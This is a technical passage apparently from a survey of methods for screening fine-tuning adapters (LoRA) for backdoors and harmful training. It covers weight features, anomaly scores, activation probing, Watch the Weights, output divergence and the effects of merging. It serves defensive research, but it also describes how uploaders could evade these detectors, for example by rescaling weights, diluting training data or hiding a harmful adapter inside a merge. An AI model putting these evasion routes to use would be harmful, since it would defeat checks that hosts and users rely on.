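where g is σ₁ − σ₂ and ε is smaller than g. The concentrated update has a gap of 3, so a disturbance of strength 0.3 turns u₁ by at most 6.4 degrees. The even update has no gap. It has no unique leading direction, and a tiny disturbance can send u₁ almost anywhere within the space of its four directions.

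Rounding the adapter's own weights to 4 bits lowered the AUROC of u₁ for recognising the subject's age only from 0.992 to 0.990. This result does not carry over to merged models, because the rounding steps are different. Rounding an adapter file uses steps suited to the adapter's small numbers, while merging uses steps suited to the much larger base weights, as in Sandha and colleagues' experiment.

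A host can measure how unusual a direction is by comparing it with a normal one. Paul averages a set of healthy adapters into a centroid, then takes the cosine between each leading left singular vector of a new adapter and the corresponding vector of the centroid. If the new vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the centroid's is (0, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.8. A host could also replace the centroid with a direction chosen for its connection to safety. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For vectors of 12,288 numbers, the cosine between random directions is typically about 0.01. Harmless adapters on unfamiliar subjects and harmful adapters could therefore all have cosines near zero, and the score would not distinguish them.

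### From features to an OOD score

To turn features into an OOD score, the host computes them for every adapter in the reference population. It usually rescales each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that features with large values don't dominate the score. The host then needs a rule for measuring how far a new adapter lies from the population.

The Mahalanobis distance from the previous section is one such rule. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applies it to a model's internal activations, taking the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ from a trusted set. The same recipe works for adapters, with x as the list of features. For two rescaled features z₁ and z₂ with correlation c, the distance is

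(z₁² + z₂² − 2c z₁z₂) / (1 − c²)

Suppose the features are the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value, and their correlation among normal adapters is 0.9. An adapter that is one standard deviation above average in both features scores 0.2/0.19, or about 1. One that is one standard deviation above average in norm but one below in largest singular value scores 3.8/0.19 = 20. Neither value is unusual alone, but together they indicate a large update without the usual dominant piece.

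The host has to estimate Σ from the reference population, which gets harder as the number of features grows. With 20 features, Σ has 210 distinct entries. With the 12,480 numbers in the list of u₁ vectors, it has about 78 million, too many for 957 adapters to determine. The estimated Σ then has no inverse, so the distance cannot be computed with the formula. One solution is to measure the distance only along the few directions in which the population varies most, a variant that *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* also tries.

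A nearest-neighbour score is 1 minus the highest cosine between the new adapter's features and those of any reference adapter, so it does not require Σ. It helps when the reference population consists of several separate groups. For example, if all portrait adapters point along (1, 0) and all landscape adapters along (0, 1), their average direction is halfway between the two. A new adapter pointing in that direction has a cosine of 1 with the average, so it looks more normal than the portrait and landscape adapters, which each have a cosine of 0.71. The nearest-neighbour score instead ranks the new adapter as more unusual, with a score of 0.29 compared with 0 for the others. However, one harmful adapter in the reference population makes every similar adapter look normal.

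Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a third kind of score. It finds the directions in which the reference adapters vary most, keeps the first few and rebuilds each new adapter from those alone. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. If the reference adapters vary mainly along the first two of three coordinates and have a mean of zero, PCA rebuilds (3, 1, 2) as (3, 1, 0), and the score is 4. But it rebuilds (100, 0, 0) perfectly, so an adapter that is extreme along one of the kept directions gets a score of zero, even though its Mahalanobis distance would be large.

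The main directions depend on how the adapters in the population differ. Paul applied PCA to the complete updates of adapters trained with identical settings except for the training goal. The first component explained 20.6% of the variance and perfectly separated harmful from unhelpful goals without any labels. The second correlated with training length (ρ = 0.59). Uploaded adapters also differ in rank, software, subject and base model, and any of these could dominate instead. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues pooled shape and size features from 2,104 adapters for three language model families and found that model family was the main source of variation, ahead of whether an adapter contained a backdoor.

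Few studies have tested such scores directly on adapters. Africa and colleagues tested two novelty scores computed from the u₁ features, PCA reconstruction error and nearest-neighbour cosine. In each test, they left one category of adapters out of the reference population and checked whether it looked novel. Scenes had an AUROC of 0.92 and stood out almost as clearly as textures. Human age did not stand out, possibly because the remaining population, which covered birds, objects, animals and plants, was so varied that faces fell within its normal range.

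Paul's earliest pilot shows a worse problem with scores based on averages. It included four adapters trained for between 50 and 600 steps to prefer harmful answers. At 600 steps, their behaviour differed most from that of the healthy adapters, yet the average norm, effective rank and stable rank were all within 4% of the healthy averages. The adapters with less training were probably further from those averages, because their norms were still growing. If so, an OOD score built on these averages would have rated the most harmful adapter as the most normal. The pattern across individual layers still separated the groups, so averaging had removed useful information. The pilot had only seven adapters, so it warns of this failure but can't reliably show how often it occurs.

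### The same features with labels

A supervised detector can use the same features, but it learns from labelled examples which features matter and whether high or low values indicate harm.

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, uses the updates to the query, key, value and output weight matrices in the attention mechanism of a language model's 21st layer. It computes five features of each update: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the entropy and the kurtosis. Together these form a signature of 20 numbers.

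For each model family they computed the signature for 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, and rescaled each number as above. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total t into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

They set the threshold using adapters that were not used for fitting. If every backdoored adapter scored above every harmless one, they placed the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest harmless score to the lowest backdoored score. For example, if those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.35. The detector made no errors in their tests on new adapters made in the same way.

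An example with one feature shows how this differs from an OOD score. Suppose that backdoored adapters tend to have high concentration, and that the detector has learned a weight of 2 for it. An adapter three standard deviations above average gets a total of 6 and a score of 0.998, while one three standard deviations below average gets a total of −6 and a score of 0.002. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 9 for both, so a host using it would flag a harmless adapter with an unusually even update as readily as a backdoored one. The host could flag only high concentration, but it would need to know that high values, rather than low ones, indicate a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the direction that indicates a backdoor can reverse for a feature from one model family to another.

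Labels also help by reducing the influence of irrelevant variation. In Paul's classifier, the average weight on direction features was 10 times that on shape features and 30 times that on size features. An OOD score on the same rescaled features is computed without harm labels, so it can't learn to favour direction in this way. However, a supervised detector learns only from the harmful examples it gets, so it can fail on adapters unlike them. Paul's classifier failed completely on adapters made by an unfamiliar method.

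### Learned encoders

Researchers can train a neural network to turn an adapter's weights into an embedding, a list of numbers, instead of choosing features by hand. W2T, the encoder built by Han and colleagues, starts from the QR method. Each piece of each update, with its two singular vectors and its singular value, becomes one token, a short list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, processes the tokens from one matrix and averages them, with stronger pieces counting for more. A second transformer combines the results from all the matrices into a single embedding for the adapter, using each matrix's layer and type.

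Han and colleagues trained W2T to predict facts about each adapter's training data and compared it with four other encoders. The AUROC is an average over all the attributes in a collection.

| Adapters | Training data for each adapter | What the encoder predicted | W2T | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,177 for images | 21 photos of one person | 40 facial attributes | 0.896 | 0.895 |
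| 11,788 for images | One photo of a bird | 312 bird attributes | 0.737 | 0.698 |
| 20,000 for text | One short text | 28 emotions | 0.613 | 0.518 |

GLNet, which also handles the different ways of writing the same BA, was the best alternative on the two image collections. It practically equaled W2T on faces, the test described in the previous section, which suggests that W2T's transformers added little there. The low result for emotions illustrates that weights do not record everything about the training data in a readable form.

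W2T was much better at predicting performance. For adapters trained with varying settings on a set of school science questions, it predicted accuracy to within 0.32 percentage points on average, with a ρ of 0.95 between predicted and actual rankings. These adapters shared a dataset, a base model and a rank, so the test shows that weights can be used to predict how well training went when conditions are very uniform.

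These results are all supervised, but a host could still use the embeddings for an OOD score, such as the distance to the nearest reference adapter. Han and colleagues came closest to testing this idea with a search task. They took the encoder trained on science questions and used distances between embeddings to search a mixed collection covering four tasks for adapters with the same task as a given adapter. On a scale where 100 means that the ten best matches are in ideal order, W2T averaged 65.7, and a plain cosine between raw weights averaged 35.7. Most of W2T's lead came from a harder set of science questions (99.1 against 39.9) and from programming (88.0 against 24.4). On mathematical word problems it did worse than the raw cosine (25.0 against 33.4). This is a concern for OOD scoring, which has to work on adapters unlike those used to train the encoder.

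An encoder can also learn without labels. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on about 5,700 of the 65,000 synthetic-face adapters described in the previous section. When they disturbed an adapter's compressed version and decoded it, the resulting adapter still generated faces, though distorted ones. Comparable disturbances to the raw weights reduced the images to texture. The autoencoder had evidently learned something about which weights make a working face adapter. Its reconstruction error would be a natural OOD score, but they did not test it as one.

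An uploader might be able to change such a score by rescaling A and B, because the autoencoder reads their raw entries. The experiment's 65,000 adapters represent only 9,256 people, and adapters of the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. A threshold set on those test adapters could therefore be too strict for a harmless adapter of a new person.

Mixed ranks are a practical obstacle for any encoder that expects fixed-size inputs. Grävinghoff and colleagues padded the shorter adapters so that one autoencoder could handle both rank 1 and rank 2, but adapters on public sites span a much wider range, including rank 128. Han and colleagues tested W2T only on single, unmerged adapters and state that it does not yet cover merged or combined ones.

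## Scores computed from the merged model's responses

A weight score counts every change to the weights, but a model uses its weights only to multiply activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. As the small example in the first section showed, an update can have no effect on some inputs. If only such inputs reached the layer in practice, the merged model would behave exactly like the base model, however unusual its weights looked. A host can check this by running the merged model, but it has to choose which inputs to use.

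Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, found that differences in activations grouped adapters by subject better than raw adapter weights did. For each of three language models, they trained 15 LoRA adapters, three for each of five subjects, including law, medicine and computer code. They ran each merged model and its base on the same five prompts and averaged the differences between their activations. The prompts had almost no content, and one asked for a response to the input "Input". On a scale from −1 to 1 for how tightly adapters for the same subject clustered, the activation differences scored 0.61 and the raw weights −0.04. However, the raw weights were a weak baseline, and features computed from BA would have been a fairer comparison.

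### Gaussian probing

An image generator of the diffusion type starts from an array of random numbers and removes a little of the noise at each of a series of steps. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. Gaussian probing, the method of Suriyakumar and colleagues, runs the merged model on such noise and records what happens inside it:

1. Draw m arrays of noise, called probes. Every entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
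2. Run the merged model on each probe for T denoising steps, without writing a prompt.
3. At every step, record the activations at a chosen layer, such as the middle block of the network.
4. Average these activations over the steps and then over the probes.
5. Pass the average to a linear classifier trained on labelled adapters.

In its simplest form, the average is

Φ(ΔW) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(ΔW; νⱼ)

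where νⱼ is the j-th probe, Hₜ is the list of activations at step t, and ΔW stands for the updates to all the layers together. Only the last step uses labels, and it makes the method a supervised detector. A host could instead measure how far Φ lies from its values for a reference population, which would give an OOD score, but Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only classifiers.

Their argument for the method rests on a linear approximation. For a small update,

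Hₜ(ΔW; ν) − Hₜ(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ(ν) vec(ΔW)

where vec(ΔW) is a single list of all the weight changes and Jₜ is the Jacobian matrix of the base model. Each entry of the Jacobian is the rate at which one activation changes as one weight changes. Suppose an activation responds to three weights at rates of 4, 0.5 and 0. An adapter that changes the weights by (0.1, 0, 0) moves the activation by 0.4. An adapter that changes them by (0, 0, 5) doesn't move it at all, although its Frobenius norm is 50 times as large. The approximation gets worse for large updates, because the rates themselves change. This doesn't affect the procedure, which runs the actual merged model, but it weakens the argument that a simple linear classifier should be enough.

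Averaging over probes can also remove real effects. If an adapter moves a pair of activations by (1, 0.2) on one probe and by (−1, 0.2) on another, the average shift is (0, 0.2), so the larger effect cancels out. An adapter that pulls every picture towards the same subject should have a consistent effect that survives averaging. One that acts only when the prompt contains a particular word might have little effect on the average, because the probes have no prompt.

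Noise has two advantages over prompts. The model already starts from noise, so the host doesn't have to guess what users will ask for. Noise also contains no information about an adapter's rank or training data, so any difference between two adapters' averages must come from what the adapters do to the model.

The host never runs the decoder, so no finished image appears. This matters most for child sexual abuse material, where even attempting to generate it can be unlawful. But the denoising steps still turn the noise most of the way into a compressed image, so the method avoids generating images only in that the host doesn't decode the result. Some related methods train their probes to separate the classes better. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this, because trained probes might lead a model to generate illegal material, and using them might count as intent to do so.

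They used the same noise for every adapter and a deterministic denoising procedure. Most of their experiments used 1,024 or 512 probes, but those on abuse adapters for FLUX, a much larger model, used only 4. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of probes, so the error with 4 probes is 16 times the error with 1,024. Using the same 4 probes for every adapter should remove much of this error from comparisons between adapters.

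No single layer was best on every measure, so the researchers combined several. They also had to record activations from the text encoder, the part of an image generator that processes the prompt, because some adapters change only that part.

### Choosing text for a language model

The host has to supply text because language models don't start from noise. Xu and colleagues found that the choice of text made a large difference. Their generic instructions gave the clustering score of 0.61, while Wikipedia passages gave 0.44 and prompts about particular subjects gave 0.42. They suggest that a prompt about a subject suppresses a model's own specialisation. A single generic prompt scored 0.57, and using 20 was no better than using five. Taking activations from the first token of the prompt instead of the last lowered the score to 0.22.

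Activations also reflect how an adapter was trained, although running the model reduces this influence. When the three adapters for each subject had different learning rates, the average clustering score fell from 0.61 to 0.38, and for one of the three base models the score fell to 0.23.

A model's activations on unrelated text can reveal what it was fine-tuned to do. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They averaged the differences in activations between the fine-tuned and original models over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. An AI agent that received these differences in readable form and could question the models five times identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An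 agent that could ask 50 questions but did not receive the differences identified it in 39%.

Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left little or none of these traces, and that mixing ordinary web text into the narrow data removed most of them. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the core topic. The mixing sometimes weakened what the model learned, most clearly in one small Llama model. An uploader could still use it to hide an adapter's purpose, and an ordinary uploader might hide it by accident.

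A host could track one direction with a known connection to safety instead of the whole shift. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses the refusal direction, along which a model's activations differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters turned this direction substantially further from its original position than a clean adapter did. The experiment included only one clean adapter, which is too few to tell how far harmless adapters normally turn it.

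### Watch the Weights

The method of Zhong and Raghunathan takes directions from the weights and then watches the running model for unusual activity along them. The leading left singular vectors of ΔW are the directions in which fine-tuning can push a layer's output hardest. An input that sets off something learned in fine-tuning should therefore produce activations unusually far along one of them. The procedure is as follows:

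1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for the two matrices whose outputs feed directly into the model's running state. One belongs to the attention mechanism and the other to the feed-forward block.
2. Keep the 20 leading left singular vectors of each difference.
3. Run ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model. At every token, compute the cosine between the activations and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
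4. Flag a new chat if any cosine falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

For example, suppose one direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and its cosines in ordinary chats ranged from −0.2 to 0.3. A token with activations (3, 1, 4) has a cosine of 0.98, which is above that range, so the method flags the chat.

False alarms should become rarer as the number of ordinary chats grows. If n chats come from the same source, the newest has a 1 in n chance of having the highest value along a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,160 directions, because the method skips the last three layers. Each direction has separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which doubles the limit to about 10% with 45,000 chats. The measured rates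 were below 1%, probably because a chat that is extreme along one direction is often extreme along others.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on language models that had learned to fulfil harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the table, a prompt is flagged if the method detected it before the model began to answer, and a completion is flagged if the method detected it by the end of the answer.

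| Training method | Trigger | Versions tested | Triggered prompts flagged | Triggered completions flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One string | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three strings together | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three strings | 1 | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 1 | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
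| Full fine-tuning | One string | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two strings together | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two strings | 15 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One string | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Their summary gives a detection range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA adapter's 66.7%. They blame two of the adapter's trigger strings, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats. But when they trained a replacement with three rare strings, the method still flagged only 69.7% of completions, so common words can't be the main explanation. The 93.3% for full fine-tuning is less worrying because all the misses came from versions saved in the first 200 training steps, before the backdoor had fully formed.

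An earlier version reported much lower detection for full fine-tuning, averaging 99%, 56% and 73% of completions for the three trigger types. The training data had made those models incoherent, so Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the data and trained new models. The improvement suggests that detection depends on how cleanly someone has trained the backdoor, which a host can't control. The false alarm rate also depends on the chats, and it reached 1.3% for one model on 1,000 prompts from a different collection.

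A much simpler response score measures the total size of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations for each prompt. On the five models trained with poisoned human feedback, with a threshold set to flag about 2% of ordinary chats, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two models but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, because the same training had taught the models to refuse such prompts and the total size can't distinguish that change from the backdoor. Monitoring separate directions caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in all five models.

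The method was less consistent on three models that other researchers had trained to forget something. It flagged 91% of answers to questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of answers about harmful topics in another, but only 36% in the third, which had lost hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. It flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary chats. The directions still affected behaviour. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the unusual activity from the third model's activations, it regained 77% of the accuracy it had lost on biology questions and 39% on security questions.

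For a host that screens adapters, the main limitation is that the method flags individual chats instead of rating the adapter. It can flag a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. Because each flagged chat widens the normal range, the same trigger may pass unnoticed the next time unless the host acts on the first alarm. Zhong and Raghunathan also audited whole models by running a million chats through each and reading those with the most extreme values, but this finds only behaviour that appears in the chats.

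An uploader could also defeat the subtraction by reordering the model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. The difference from the base weights would then be so large that it would be easy to notice. This is mainly a concern for uploads of complete merged models, since a low-rank adapter generally can't make such a change.

### Comparing the two models' outputs

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, so a host can also compare the outputs of the merged and base models. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

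KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(u) ln(p(u) / q(u))

Here p(u) is the merged model's probability for token u, q(u) is the base model's, and the sum is over all tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens and the prompt is a request for a phishing email.

| Next token | Base model, q | Merged model, p | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Sure | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| Well | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

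The divergence is 1.62. It would be zero if the two models had the same probabilities. Swapping p and q gives 1.19, so the host has to use the same order every time.

Suppose a harmless adapter makes a model talk like a pirate, and the prompt asks for a bread recipe. If the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.90 to 0.20, that of "Ahoy" rises from 0.05 to 0.70, and that of a third token again rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the divergence is also 1.62.

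For a whole response, the host lets the merged model write an answer, computes the divergence at each token and adds up the results. It repeats this for several answers and takes the average. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this quantity to help estimate how often a model makes a rare mistake, such as writing code that leaks a secret through its running time. They split the divergence into three parts:

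D = d(P₁ ‖ P₀) + P₁K_fail + (1 − P₁)K_other

P₀ and P₁ are the failure rates of the base and changed models, and d is the divergence between those two rates. K_fail measures how much the mix of failing answers has changed, and K_other does the same for all other answers.

If harmful answers rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the first part would be only 0.014. An adapter that opened every answer with a greeting the base model used 5% of the time would add about 3.0 to the last part, roughly 200 times as much. This is why, as Reichherzer and colleagues point out, the divergence alone gives no information about the failures.

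They did find a case where divergence and failures rose together. For six adapters of the same base model, they gradually reversed each adapter's effect on token probabilities, continuing past the base model's own probabilities until failures became common. The failure rates of all six followed roughly the same curve when plotted against divergence, over about four orders of magnitude. But the adapters shared one prompt and one type of failure, and the procedure was designed to produce that failure. Adapters on a public site have many purposes, so there is little reason to expect them to follow a common curve.

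Output comparisons can make a backdoor look normal. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the first tokens that one backdoored model produced in response to different kinds of prompt. Its answers to harmful prompts with the trigger resembled its answers to harmless prompts, because both often began with "Sure". Its answers to harmful prompts without the trigger stood out more, because the model refused and usually began with "Sorry". Comparing the model with its base model on the same triggered prompt should work better, since the base model would probably refuse, but the host can only do this if it has the trigger.

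### What each method costs

All these methods require the base model as well as the adapter, and all leave the host with choices that can change the result.

| Method | What the host has to choose | Work for each new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian probing | Probes, denoising steps and layers | 30,720 passes through the network with 1,024 probes and 30 steps, or 120 with 4 probes |
| Average activation difference | Prompts, layer and token position | 5 passes with 5 prompts |
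| Watch the Weights | Ordinary chats and number of directions | Decomposing two matrices per layer, then running about 50,000 chats |
| Output divergence | Prompts, and the number and length of answers | Writing each answer with the merged model and rereading it with the base |

Watch the Weights takes far more computation than any other way to check a new language-model adapter, because every adapter needs its own normal ranges. In most of the experiments, the model generated 50 tokens for each chat, or about 2.5 million tokens in total. That computation is easier to justify for a company that runs one fine-tuned model for many users, since checking each further token requires only a few dozen cosines per layer.

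Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that running models on test inputs is impractical when a host has thousands of adapters and doesn't know the trigger. Five passes per adapter take little compute, so the number of adapters need not make testing impractical, but the unknown trigger is a harder problem.

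## What combining several adapters does to a score

A host can check every adapter separately and still not know how a combination of them will score. For each layer, the merged update is usually a weighted sum,

ΔW = λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + … + λₙΔWₙ

where the user chooses the weights λ. Setting every λ to 1 gives a plain sum, and setting every λ to 1/n gives an average. The same adapters can score very differently under the two settings.

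### How merging changes the size of an update

For two adapters, the squared Frobenius norm of the merged update is

‖λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂‖² = λ₁²‖ΔW₁‖² + λ₂²‖ΔW₂‖² + 2λ₁λ₂⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩

The inner product ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two updates. It is zero when the updates are orthogonal. With more than two adapters, there is one such term for each pair.

Suppose four adapters have orthogonal updates of norm 1. Their sum has norm √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, and their average has norm 2/4 = 0.5. With n such adapters, the norms are √n and 1/√n. If the host scores models by their distance from the base model, summing the four adapters gives twice the score of any one alone, and averaging them gives half. An average that includes a harmful adapter can therefore look more normal than a harmless adapter does alone.

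Some merging methods correct for this shrinkage. *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) groups similar components from different adapters, averages each group and then rescales the result to the group's average norm. The same correction would double the average in the example, giving it norm 1. Other methods shrink the update further. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested one called Model Stock, which multiplies the average update by

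t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ)

where θ is the typical angle between the updates. For orthogonal updates, cos θ is 0, so t is 0 and the merged model is simply the base model. When Hitit and colleagues used Model Stock to merge up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models, the results stayed very close to the base model in both weights and performance. The four adapters in the example could thus have a merged norm of 2, 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the method.

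Adapters also differ in the size of their updates. *DisTaC* (2025) reports that differences in training settings can make the norms of real updates vary more than fivefold. If two orthogonal updates have norms of 5 and 1, their sum has norm 5.10, only 2% more than the larger update alone. A harmful adapter with a small update could therefore have almost no effect on the norm of a merge.

### Reinforcement and cancellation

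Updates that overlap can reinforce or cancel each other. The table shows what happens to two updates of norm 1.

| Cosine between the updates | Norm of the sum | Norm of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

The low score in the last row is correct because the merged model is the base model again. Partial cancellation is more misleading. Suppose two numbers describe how formally a model writes and how readily it fulfils harmful requests. One adapter changes them by (3, 1) and another by (−3, 1), so each has norm 3.16. Their sum is (0, 2), with norm 2. Merging cancels the changes in style and doubles the harmful change, so adapters that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, even though the merged model is closer to the base than it would be with either adapter alone.

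Orthogonal updates can interfere too. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) notes that, within a single layer, adding weighted updates has exactly the same effect as adding their weighted outputs. Later layers process the combined output nonlinearly, so the effects on the model's behaviour need not add up. In the paper's experiments with merged image adapters, making the adapters orthogonal played only a limited role in the results.

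### Interference and faulty adapters

A merged model can also be far from the base because the merge has gone wrong. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, combined public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the model's existing ability survived. They first required each adapter's settings file to name exactly that base model and the total norm of the adapter's updates to exceed 1.0.

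When Aharon and colleagues added all four adapters that passed, each at full strength, accuracy fell from 0.707 to 0.603 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.628 to 0.445 on HumanEval, a programming test.

| Adapter | Norm of its update | GSM8K accuracy with this adapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.62 | 0.660 |
| Code | 1.73 | 0.685 |
| Medicine | 1.55 | 0.723 |
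| General language | 1.07 | 0.654 |

The smallest adapter did the most damage. If the updates are roughly orthogonal, the merged norm is about 16.8, and the mathematics adapter accounts for 98% of its square. A host measuring the size of the merge would therefore learn little about the other adapters, although the general language adapter reduced accuracy by at least as much as the mathematics adapter did.

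The adapters' separate changes in accuracy add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost the same as the loss from the merge. The close match is partly luck, because the code result comes from a later run and each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Still, the adapters' separate side effects could account for most of the loss without any interference between them.

Halving all four updates, which also halves the merged norm, restored GSM8K accuracy to 0.705, so in this case a smaller departure from the base went with less damage. Another method, DARE, discards a random half of each update's entries and doubles the rest. This should raise the norm by about 41%, but accuracy was 0.622, close to that of the plain sum.

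Two other adapters failed the checks. One had a norm of 0.02. The other had a norm of 46.1, and its settings file listed Llama 3 as its base, although its public page listed Llama 3.1. In a rerun where the four sound adapters scored 0.615, adding the near-zero adapter gave 0.612 and adding the wrong-base adapter gave 0.381. If the updates were orthogonal, the wrong-base adapter would raise the merged norm to about 49, so a distance score would probably flag this merge. The flag would reflect the model's loss of arithmetic ability, and the experiment did not measure harmful behaviour.

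Aharon and colleagues blame the damage on the mismatch between base models, which is plausible. But the mismatch did not cause the large norm, because the update BA is the same whichever model a user adds it to. The large norm could have caused some of the damage, and they did not report results for the adapter on Llama 3 or at a reduced strength.

An adapter's norm doesn't reliably show whether it has the wrong base model either. Of four adapters for version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, two had an earlier version listed as their base. Those two had norms of 3.6 and 7.2, while the two correct ones had norms of 5.2 and 7.5. A score based on the model's responses also ranked two Llama adapters in the wrong order. Over ten short prompts, the average KL divergence from the unmodified model was 0.10 for the wrong-base adapter and 0.42 for the sound mathematics adapter.

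Such mismatches are common. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 adapters from searches for these two models. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 were listed for a different base and 11 had near-zero norms. Six passed both checks. Many of the 41 probably work well on their listed base, but a host that built its reference population from the same search results would have a very mixed baseline. The base check also relies on the settings file, which an uploader can edit.

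### Working out which adapter contributed what

A host can test each adapter alone if it has the separate files, but the merged weights contain only the adapters' total, which many different sets of adapters could produce. For example, (2, 2) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2), but also of (3, 1) and (−1, 1). *Compress then Merge* (2026), which presents a way to merge several LoRA adapters into one, warns that merging can make it harder to trace a model's behaviour to the original providers and to audit its safety.

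The singular vectors of a merged update don't recover the directions of the individual adapters. Suppose two adapters respond to the same cue, and one adds (1, 0) to a layer's output while the other adds (0.6, 0.8). The merged update adds (1.6, 0.8), which is a single component of strength 1.79 in the direction (0.89, 0.45), midway between the original two. A detector that relies on the leading left singular vector, as Africa and colleagues' does, would use a direction that belongs to neither adapter.

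A host with a list of candidates can search for the mixture that best reproduces the merged weights. *modelDNA* (2026) does this for complete models, using samples of their weights. It recovered the published proportions of Monarch-7B, a merge of three models (0.36, 0.34 and 0.30). When the list included the model's grandparents but not its parents, the method gave one grandparent a proportion of 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than the merge recipe. An uploader who includes a private adapter in a merge creates the same problem, because the host can't put that adapter on the list.

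Measures of a merged model's similarity to each candidate parent are less informative. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares models by their attention patterns, reports similarities of 0.97, 0.96 and 1.00 between one merged model and its three parents. These scores suggest that all three are related to the merge, but they don't measure each parent's share.

Even the correct shares don't show which adapter is responsible for a behaviour. In Aharon and colleagues' merge, all four adapters had the same weight, yet their effects on GSM8K ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 1.6. To find the source of a harmful behaviour, the host would have to remove adapters one at a time and repeat a behavioural test after each removal, and it would need the separate adapter files to do this.

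### Comparing updates with the effect of safety training

Some methods for repairing fine-tuned models use direction instead of size. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two published versions of a model: an unaligned one, which only predicts text, and an aligned one, which its developer has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The adapter modifies the aligned version. For each layer, the method works as follows:

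1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to get V, the change made by alignment training.
2. Compute CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm of V. This is a fast approximation to projecting the update onto the directions in V.
3. Compute the cosine between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW.

Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that updates with a low cosine are the root cause of the loss of safety. Suppose alignment training changed a layer's output with strength 0.3 along (1, 0) and 0.1 along (0, 1). C then multiplies an update's first number by 0.285 and its second by 0.032, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.171, 0.025). The cosine between the original update and the result is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.75, the method would replace the original with the result, which is about a sixth as large.

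An update of (−0.6, −0.8) also has a cosine of 0.71, because reversing ΔW also reverses CΔW. The cosine therefore can't distinguish an update that strengthens the effect of alignment training from one that undoes it. An adapter with ΔW = −V would turn the aligned model back into the unaligned one, but it would get the same score as an adapter with ΔW = V. This makes the cosine a doubtful measure of harm, even if the repair works.

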